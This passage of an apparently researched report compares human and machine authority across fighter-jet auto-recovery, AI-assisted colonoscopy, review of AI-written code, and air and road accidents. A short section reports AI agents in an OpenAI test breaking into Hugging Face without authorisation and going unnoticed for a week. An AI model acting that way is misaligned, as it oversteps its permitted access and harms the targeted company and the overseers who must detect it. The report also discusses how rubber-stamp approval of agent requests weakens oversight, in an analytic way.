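*Auto GCAS*, by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives the highest published count of F-16 saves, at 12 jets and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page lists 11 jets and 12 pilots, probably because it is older. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that three F-22s were also saved, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in 2020.

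These counts have no comparison group. The Air Force judges afterwards that a jet would have crashed. That is easy to believe if the pilot was unconscious, but harder to establish if the pilot might have pulled up a moment later. The counts also leave out needless pull-ups, crashes the system failed to prevent, and any extra risks pilots take because they trust it. The Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes it is meant for. Combined with the Laboratory's 75% figure, this means the system would prevent almost three-quarters of F-16 deaths, but the counts do not test that estimate.

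Despite these gaps, the record is strong evidence that a machine can save lives by overruling the person, though the conditions were favourable. The hazard is easy to define, a digital map shows where it is, and the pilot usually loses no more than an attack run to a needless pull-up. The pilot also gets control back within seconds, so nobody has to decide whether the computer is the better pilot in general.

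### Doctors with and without AI

Medical AI rarely takes over like this. In colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides what to remove. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

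In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas by about eight percentage points. Everyday records show a smaller effect. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports on 17,604 colonoscopies, in which doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when they used AI and 27.3% when they did not. AI mostly helped them find very small growths. They found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about equally often with AI (5.6%) and without it (5.7%). The study adjusted for some differences between patients and doctors, but could not rule out the effects of other differences.

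Beginners seem to benefit more from AI. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, trainees at one centre found adenomas in 51.5% of examinations with AI and 27.2% without, although only 33 of the examinations used AI.

AI could also change how well doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not others, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

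| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Bainbridge would have predicted this, but three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have been searching less carefully because they had got used to waiting for the computer's marks. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them.

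There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal changes could have affected the result. The largest fall was at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, and an unusually high rate tends to fall by itself.

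The results with AI switched on are another reason for caution. The doctors' rate was 25.3% with AI, compared with 28.4% before AI arrived. If they had only lost some of their unaided skill, their rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. The difference could be chance. If it is real, either AI made the doctors worse even while they were using it, or something else lowered the rates both with and without AI. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI in those months would have helped to separate these explanations.

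Budzyń and colleagues read the same figures differently, suggesting that doctors in randomised trials may also do worse on days without AI, which would make AI look more useful than it is. That could help explain why everyday records show smaller benefits than trials do, and it deserves testing. Their study doesn't show that patients came to serious harm, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

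In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, and that this need not be harmful. They recommended that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

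Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since reported a larger study from Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

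| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval includes a small loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the two estimates use different measures, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

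The two studies may both be right, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI was gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill may fade once doctors have to search for themselves again. This is only partly reassuring for a hospital, because if its AI breaks down without warning, its doctors, like the Polish ones, will have had no time to get back into practice.

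### Reviewing code written by AI

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviews each code change. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

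In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers roughly reached it in ten months. AI wrote hardly any of the changes at the start of the period and about 90% of them by the end. Compared with early 2025, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

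| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, those 100 had become 310, and about 99 had no human review, a roughly ninefold increase. On the same scale, the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, but reviewers could not keep up with the growth in the total.

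Quality did not visibly collapse. Developers undid no larger a share of completed changes than before, and after AI-written changes they made bug fixes no more often than they added new features. The automated reviewers may have done the job well enough, or the human reviews may not have been catching much. But these measures would miss a fault that nobody notices for a year, or code that works but that nobody understands, and He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company was also enthusiastic about AI and had many new projects, so a firm with older code might have a different experience.

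Human review is patchy in open-source projects too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A careful project would probably review these contributors' changes more closely, although the changes may have been simpler.

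When people do review AI-written code, they may have to work harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written and human-written changes went through about the same number of rounds, but the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion.

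A company might look at how often its developers approve what an AI agent asks to do. At He and colleagues' company, reviewers and authors completed AI-written pull requests about as often as others, and the overall completion rate slipped from 91% to 85%. But an approval rate reveals little about how carefully people check. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests to run commands on a developer's computer, and 50 of them would do damage. Two developers respond as follows:

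- The first reads every request, and blocks 40 of the harmful ones and 10 harmless ones.
- The second reads nothing and blocks 50 at random, of which two or three happen to be harmful.

Both approve 95% of the requests. The first lets ten harmful commands through and the second about 47. The approval rate depends on e, h and f in the override condition, so h cannot be calculated from that rate alone.

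An approval rate can still prove that checking has failed if the agent's error rate is known. If 5% of requests are harmful and a developer approves 99% of all requests, the developer has blocked at most a fifth of the harmful ones. A low approval rate does not prove that checking works, because the developer may be blocking many harmless requests. Approval without comment is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong. A company could test whether people are checking by planting harmless errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans.

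### Weaker part, bottleneck or handler of exceptions

People in these records are in one of three situations, each with a different remedy. If a person is the weaker part, the designer can give the machine more authority. If there are too few people for the work, the company can hire more or produce less for them to check. If people handle the exceptions, they have to be available and have practiced recently when one comes up.

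Judging by crashes alone, average human drivers were the weaker part on ordinary city streets. Waymo's remote staff handle exceptions, and could become a bottleneck if the fleet grows faster than their numbers. The F-16 pilots were the weaker part for a few seconds before they flew the aircraft home. Trainee doctors spotted growths in the bowel better with AI's help, but in the Norwegian record, experienced doctors did about as well without it.

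The human code reviewers were clearly a bottleneck. It is unknown whether they were also worse than the automated reviewers at finding faults, because the company did not test how many each would catch in the same changes. Hiring more people makes sense only if they find faults that the software misses, rather than mostly approving what it has already checked.

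## Accident investigations and the rules they changed

Records of daily work show how often people and machines fail, but rarely why. After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct events second by second from flight recorders, radio recordings and interviews. One such investigation led to a rule that pilots must follow a machine's instructions even when a person tells them to do the opposite.

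### Überlingen, 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were flying on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. TCAS first alerts the pilots to traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots have to carry out themselves. The computers in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

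A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The table follows the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both descend |
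| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend and thought he had solved the problem. He did not know about the TCAS instructions, because no automatic link sent them to the ground. The TCAS computers had the height and position of both aircraft, but not the controller's instructions.

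The Tupolev's crew had received both instructions and had to choose between them. A copilot who had no official role on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

The rules were unclear about who had authority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. Only the Boeing's pilots had practised with TCAS in a simulator.

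The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the Swiss air traffic company, which had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. The controller was covering two workstations and dealing with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance staff had switched off a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and nobody had told him. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

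According to the BFU, the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had instead followed TCAS, with one aircraft climbing and the other descending at the required 1,500 feet per minute for the last 25 seconds, they would have passed about 1,250 feet apart. Either solution would have been good enough if both crews had followed it, so the crash does not show that the controller's was worse than the computer's.

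### Why pilots now follow the machine

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. ICAO's later procedures, summarised in the controllers' guide *ACAS* (the general name for such systems), require this. European law also requires pilots to respond immediately to an advisory, even against a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft. The rule is in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) and in the text that the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* reproduces.

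There are reasons to rank TCAS above the controller, even if any clear rule would have prevented this collision. TCAS can instruct both crews at the same moment, while a controller speaks to one at a time and may not get through. According to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, TCAS also has more accurate and more frequently updated data than the controller's radar, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The BFU adds that TCAS is a last line of defence. If a crew checked an advisory with the controller first, there might be too little time left to avoid a collision.

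Pilots can sometimes see the other aircraft, but this is not always a good reason to let them decide, because they may be looking at the wrong one, especially at night. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle make the final decision, but thought they had no better basis for it than TCAS could give them.

TCAS takes priority over the controller only briefly. *ACAS Bulletin 22* explains that pilots must obey the controller until TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which according to ICAO usually happens 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. Once the danger has passed, the crew returns to the controller's instructions. In 2005, Inagaki still described the advisory as advice that a pilot could disregard if sure it was wrong. The present rules give pilots much less freedom to do that, though a pilot can still refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger the aircraft.

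TCAS needed changes too. It could already reverse an instruction if the other crew did the opposite of their own, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same altitude, so TCAS never reversed the instruction. Engineers improved this logic in version 7.1, which European law made compulsory for larger aircraft. The European Commission has since amended the regulation to also accept a newer system, ACAS Xa.

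The rule works only if both crews follow it, because the TCAS in each aircraft depends on the other crew following theirs. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, describes a Boeing 767 pilot who obeyed a controller's instruction to climb while TCAS was telling him to descend, and who passed 400 feet vertically from an Airbus whose pilot was following TCAS. Near Bern in 2011, the vertical gap shrank to 50 feet after a crew abandoned the TCAS manoeuvre and followed the controller, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has warned that crews may read some manuals as permission to disregard a TCAS advisory if they think they can see the other aircraft.

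Überlingen is good evidence for ranking a machine above a person when two parties have to coordinate within seconds, but weaker evidence for doing so elsewhere. A driver who swerves around a fallen ladder, for example, does not usually need another driver to have received the opposite instruction.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved false sensor data, unlike the Überlingen collision, where the machine's data were good. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

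*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigators at the NTSB, examined how Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to deal with such a failure. Boeing expected pilots to notice the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column and correct the tail with a switch on the column. If the problem continued, it expected them to cut power to the tail's motor with two other switches. HeraldNet reports that Boeing assumed "immediate and appropriate" action and had checked this assumption in a simulator with highly trained test pilots, who saw only a single alert.

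| What certification assumed | What the crews faced |
|---|---|
| One recognisable problem, the tail moving by itself | A shaking control column, a stall warning, and conflicting speed and height readings |
| A correction that would hold | MCAS acting again about five seconds after a correction |
| A procedure familiar from training | For Lion Air, a system that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual |

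The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes alarms that shook, clacked and lit up throughout the Ethiopian cockpit. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in a statement that the crews' responses had differed from what Boeing and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), expected. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) explains that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

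A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, Boeing had assumed that *r*, the chance of a proper response in time, was close to 1.

The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. Before the second crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond (FAA, 2022). The Ethiopian crew correctly identified the problem and cut power to the tail's motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail enough by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they could not recover.

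Pilots formally had authority over MCAS because they could override it, but they had to keep doing so because it did not shut off in response to their corrections. Inagaki describes a similar conflict in an Airbus that crashed at Nagoya in 1994. The pilot accidentally selected a mode that made the autopilot climb, then tried to land. The autopilot counteracted his efforts to descend as if they were a disturbance, until the aircraft stalled.

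The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once for each event and never push harder than pilots could counter with the column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. A law passed that December requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate safety-critical functions without a pilot's command. One of the NTSB's seven recommendations was that manufacturers test their assumptions against the effects of multiple alerts. The changes to MCAS are the most reassuring of these measures because they protect passengers even if the pilots are slow to understand what is happening.

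### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot. The 2012 report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found that ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the computers rejected them and the autopilot disconnected. The system also turned off the protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

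The pilot at the controls took over about a second later, far sooner than the average driver in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings had been wrong for less than a minute, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

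An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, but nothing had prepared the pilots for the disconnection. The computers had correctly detected that the speed readings were unreliable, yet no message identified this as the cause. The crew still had reliable information about the aircraft's pitch and engine power, and keeping both steady would have been enough to fly safely. Later, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat as valid, and it returned when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

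The BEA found that the crew never recognised the stall, and it recommended more training in manual flying at high altitude. Regulators had already ordered airlines to replace the type of speed probe involved, and in 2014 ICAO added training in recovering from a loss of control to its standards. Such training prepares pilots to take over but does not give them more warning that they will have to.

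Automation can also hide a problem until a person takes control. Inagaki cites a Boeing 747 that had an engine fail near San Francisco in 1985. The autopilot kept compensating for the uneven thrust while the pilots concentrated on the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and dived more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. He might have avoided the dive if the autopilot had shown how much it was compensating.

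### Tempe, 2018

A person may also have to watch for failures the machine does not detect. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away and could have stopped within about 25 metres by braking hard.

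Uber's software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash, but it waited a second before acting because Uber wanted to avoid needless hard braking. It alerted the safety driver 0.2 seconds before the crash.

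The safety driver had authority to brake at any time, but had been looking at a phone and glanced up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for weak risk assessment and for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop watching reliable automation. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

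Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but Uber disabled it while Uber's software was driving. In simulations of 20 variations of the crash, Volvo's system avoided a collision in 17 and greatly reduced the speed in the other three. This less advanced system might therefore have been the simplest improvement on the human supervisor. However, Volvo supplied the simulations, and leaving both braking systems on could have caused conflicts.

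Uber later put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. The NTSB wanted the federal government to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing. The government did not do so, but in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The safety driver was the last person who could have prevented the death, but had no part in designing the job or the software. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

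### San Francisco, December 2025

A power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, while Waymo's cars were operating there without safety drivers. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that the cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

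Suppose 30 employees each take half a minute to answer a car's request, so together they can answer 60 a minute. If 90 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes it contains 600 requests, and the next car has to wait ten minutes, even if every employee is doing the job well.

According to Waymo, its remote staff had the authority to confirm a decision the cars could usually make themselves. The company added this check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It now plans to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue of confirmation requests, but it also removes a check. Waymo does not report how often the staff's answers prevented a mistake, and independent investigators would need that figure to judge whether the change makes the cars safer.

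### Qantas 72, 2008

People sometimes save a failing machine. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three units that supply flight data began sending bursts of false readings. According to the 2011 report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the flight computers mishandled these readings and suddenly pitched the nose down, throwing passengers and crew against the ceiling. The nose pitched down again less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

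The pilots did not know what was wrong. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. Once it did, he recovered the lost height and flew by hand while the crew dealt with a stream of warnings. They diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate.

The computers could filter out most false readings, but not two bursts about 1.2 seconds apart. This was the only known time the flaw had caused a dive in over 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. Airbus redesigned the software. Ordinary testing was unlikely to find such a fault, and it was valuable that the crew could respond without understanding it.

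The crew could not prevent the first dive, though, and the false command was brief, so the investigation cannot establish that everyone would have died without them. It does show that they helped afterwards, when they stopped trusting the automation, chose a nearby airport and landed an aircraft whose computers might have pitched it down again.

### Capable machines with the wrong aims

In the MAX and Qantas cases, the machines received false data. Better data would not correct a machine that pursues the wrong aim. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

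The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, people at the company took until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, to find that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents could cooperate on a large scale, but they used that ability in an attack nobody had authorised. If they had been more capable, they might have got further before anyone noticed.

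### What investigations leave out

Investigators usually start with a failure. If a pilot corrects an autopilot, or a car brakes before hitting someone, there is often nothing to investigate. Accident reports therefore help explain how a human-machine system can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit, and the crew cut power to the tail's motor and reached Jakarta safely. Their report left out important details, including the shaking control column, so the engineers had less information to help them find the fault. The rescue received close attention only because the next flight crashed. Similarly, the BEA examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which Airbus crews had lost reliable speed readings while cruising, and all the crews had kept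 control.

The NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019) gives a rough estimate of what accident statistics miss. It combines an estimate that pilots deal with equipment malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights with the common figure that human error contributes to up to 80% of accidents. Together, these imply that pilots managed a malfunction on about 157,000 flights for every accident involving human error. This ratio greatly overstates how many crashes pilots prevented, since many of the malfunctions would not have caused one, but it shows how much successful work accident records omit.

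Accident reports leave out successful recoveries, so they can make whoever is in charge look worse than the alternative. Suppose a sensor fails 1,000 times. Pilots would recover the aircraft 990 times, and an automatic system 980 times. If pilots are in charge, investigators will write ten reports about pilots who failed and none about the automatic system. Readers may conclude that the automatic system should take over, although that would double the number of crashes. If the automatic system is in charge, readers may conclude from its twenty crashes that pilots should take over. They would be right, but only by luck, because the reports don't show how often pilots would have failed.

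A single accident also can't show whether a proposed remedy is safe overall. Inagaki argues that a Boeing 757 crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 could have been avoided if the computer had retracted the speed brakes when the pilots applied full power to escape a mountain. The argument is convincing because pilots almost never want speed brakes and full power at once. But investigators can't tell from the crash how often the brakes would retract automatically at the wrong time. MCAS was also meant to help pilots, and its designers learned from two crashes how badly it could behave with a false sensor reading.

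Recording successes as well as failures would help. The operator of the Boeing in the Überlingen collision required its crews to report every TCAS advisory, whether or not anything went wrong. Such reports can show how often pilots follow the advisories and how far apart the aircraft pass when they do and when they don't. But they leave out cases in which a controller noticed two aircraft converging and moved one of them five minutes before TCAS would have issued an advisory.

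## Proposals to share protection among people, machines and surroundings

At Überlingen, an automatic link between TCAS and the controller might have prevented the collision. The Japanese proposal for collaborative safety aims to provide such links by having people, machines and their surroundings exchange information during work.

### From human attention to shared information

Masao Mukaidono, an emeritus professor at Meiji University, divides safety methods into three stages. The table follows the slides of his July 2026 talk in Tokyo, *A New Philosophy of Safety*, and adds the gearbox bench as an illustration.

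| Stage | What protects people | At the gearbox bench |
|---|---|---|
| Safety 0.0 | Their own attention, with help from training and manuals | The worker watches the arm and keeps clear |
| Safety 1.0 | Separation from the machine, or stopping it | A fence surrounds the arm, and opening the gate stops it |
| Safety 2.0 | Information that people, machines and surroundings exchange | The arm slows as the worker approaches and stops if they come too close |

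According to Mukaidono, Safety 0.0 puts production first, Safety 1.0 puts safety first, and Safety 2.0 serves both. The later stages add to the earlier ones instead of replacing them, so a Safety 2.0 factory still needs guards and attentive workers.

Mukaidono and four co-authors explained the commercial attraction in a 2018 conference paper. The proceedings are on the website of INRS (2018), the French occupational-safety institute. Under Safety 1.0, a robot stops whenever someone opens the gate. Mukaidono and his co-authors asked whether it could keep running, perhaps more slowly, if the person had the right qualifications. The robot would then stop less often, and doing without fences would save floor space.

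ISO/TS 15066 already covered slowing a robot as someone approaches in 2016. Adjusting its speed for who is approaching is more distinctive but also riskier. An expert's fingers break as easily as a beginner's, so experience justifies a faster arm only if it makes the worker better at avoiding the arm. A factory would have to measure that ability, because a certificate does not show how quickly someone can pull back a hand.

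In *Symbiotic Safety*, Ishigooka, Yamada and colleagues at Hitachi suggest changing the machine's plan so that dangerous situations arise less often and less efficiency is lost to emergency stops. For example, the gearbox arm might fetch a housing from the far crate while the worker is standing near the other one.

### Who promotes it

The Institute of Global Safety Promotion (IGSAP) is a Japanese association founded in July 2016 to promote collaborative safety. Mukaidono is its honorary president. In June 2026, it had 42 full members and five supporting members, all of them companies or other organisations. It runs qualifications for safety staff and certifies products and systems as conforming to Safety 2.0, a concept it was set up to promote.

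IDEC has a more direct interest because it sells emergency-stop switches and other safety equipment. The 2018 proceedings list its executive Fujita under IGSAP on one paper and under IDEC on another. In Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, an IDEC manager presents the company's new system for stopping machines remotely as an example of collaborative safety.

Someone other than the makers of safety switches needs to check the makers' evidence, though they may well know a lot about where ordinary switches fall short. In the 2018 paper, Mukaidono and his co-authors reported that 35% of the qualified safety assessors they surveyed thought Safety 2.0 would be necessary soon, and another 56% thought it would be necessary later. An association of control-equipment makers, of which Fujita was vice-chairman in 2022, sponsors that qualification. The survey shows that the idea was popular among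 specialists, but it does not show that Safety 2.0 prevents accidents.

### What each part contributes

The IEC's white paper calls its model the "tripartite system for safety". Mukaidono's slides list the information that each of the three parts can supply:

| Part | Information |
|---|---|
| Person | Role, qualifications and experience; current health, movements and fatigue |
| Machine | Speed, program and whether it has stopped; warnings of a collision or of sharp objects |
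| Surroundings | Conditions nearby and faults; workload, procedures and changes of task |

This model treats a person's capability as changing during the day. A robot arm with information about a worker's fatigue could slow down towards the end of a shift. Fatigue is hard to measure, though, because a fast pulse may mean that the worker is exhausted or has just run up the stairs.

IDEC's engineers turned the model into a four-step scale, the Collaborative Safety Level (CSL), which they also presented in 2018. At level 1, the operator knows about machine safety and can stop the machine from anywhere in the work area. At level 2, the machine also responds to information about people, and at level 3 it also gives them information. Level 4 has a much vaguer requirement, the best possible combination of human and machine conditions.

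They applied the scale to a robot that loads IDEC's own products into a testing machine. A skilled operator and emergency-stop switches around the robot put it at level 1. Laser scanners that slow or stop the robot when someone approaches raised it to level 2, and a light showing what the robot is doing raised it to level 3. IDEC expected these changes to improve productivity and make workers feel safer, but reported no measurements of either.

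The scale records which functions are present, but not how reliably they work. A robot with a scanner that misses one person in ten could reach the same level as a robot with a much better scanner. IDEC presents CSL as an addition to safety integrity levels, and a buyer would still need to ask for both.

### Guide 127

The IEC's Advisory Committee on Safety brought the scheme into international standards work in February 2026, when it completed Guide 127, *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026). The guide is mainly for people who write standards, so it does not certify machines. IEC committees working within its scope must follow any sentence that uses "shall" but can treat those that use "should" as advice.

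The Guide defines collaborative safety as the state reached after risk reduction in which humans, machines and the operational context "mutually associate to provide protective measures". According to its notes, collaborative safety helps keep risks tolerable when they fluctuate during operation, and it can exist between people and machines that share a space without working together. The definition therefore covers a tunnel worker walking past an excavator as well as a worker assembling a gearbox with a robot.

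Guide 127 mainly supplements safeguards, the second of the three steps of risk reduction, so inherently safe design still comes before safeguards such as a camera that detects hands. The guide can also include measures that the user takes, such as fitting an extra sensor. Mukaidono says collaborative safety is worth considering when further risk reduction would depend on people's attention and overburden them, or when the surroundings keep changing.

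The introduction cites machine learning and autonomous machines as reasons to consider collaboration between people and machines. But the introduction, the scope and the definition of collaborative safety do not address the white paper's question of who is more capable. The definition applies whether the person or the machine is better at the task, and it does not specify whose decision should count when they disagree. Leaving these questions open probably made agreement easier, but a designer still has to decide who can restart the robot.

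The IEC is studying further topics for the next revision, including risk categories and types of users, such as professionals, unskilled people, maintenance staff and supervisors. The type of user matters because a supervisor needs to recognise a bad decision by the machine, while an unskilled person may only need to keep out of its way. The Guide does not apply to standards for medical devices, so it is of no direct use for the doctors and diagnostic systems in the earlier experiments.

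### A camera instead of a lookout

In one of Mukaidono's examples, a person at a tunnel site used to watch for anyone entering the area around heavy machines. Under Safety 2.0, a camera with image-recognition software detects people and sets off lights and a siren. Contact with machinery is a problem in tunnel work, and Kikkawa and colleagues, at Japan's national institute for occupational safety, chose it as one of the subjects of a research project on tunnel accidents.

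The slides do not name the site, but staff at the construction company Shimizu have described a similar system in a road tunnel in Kumamoto, southern Japan. The system protects people while machines clear broken rock at the end of the tunnel. Fencing everyone out of the area is impractical because machine operators and the person watching the rock crusher have to enter it.

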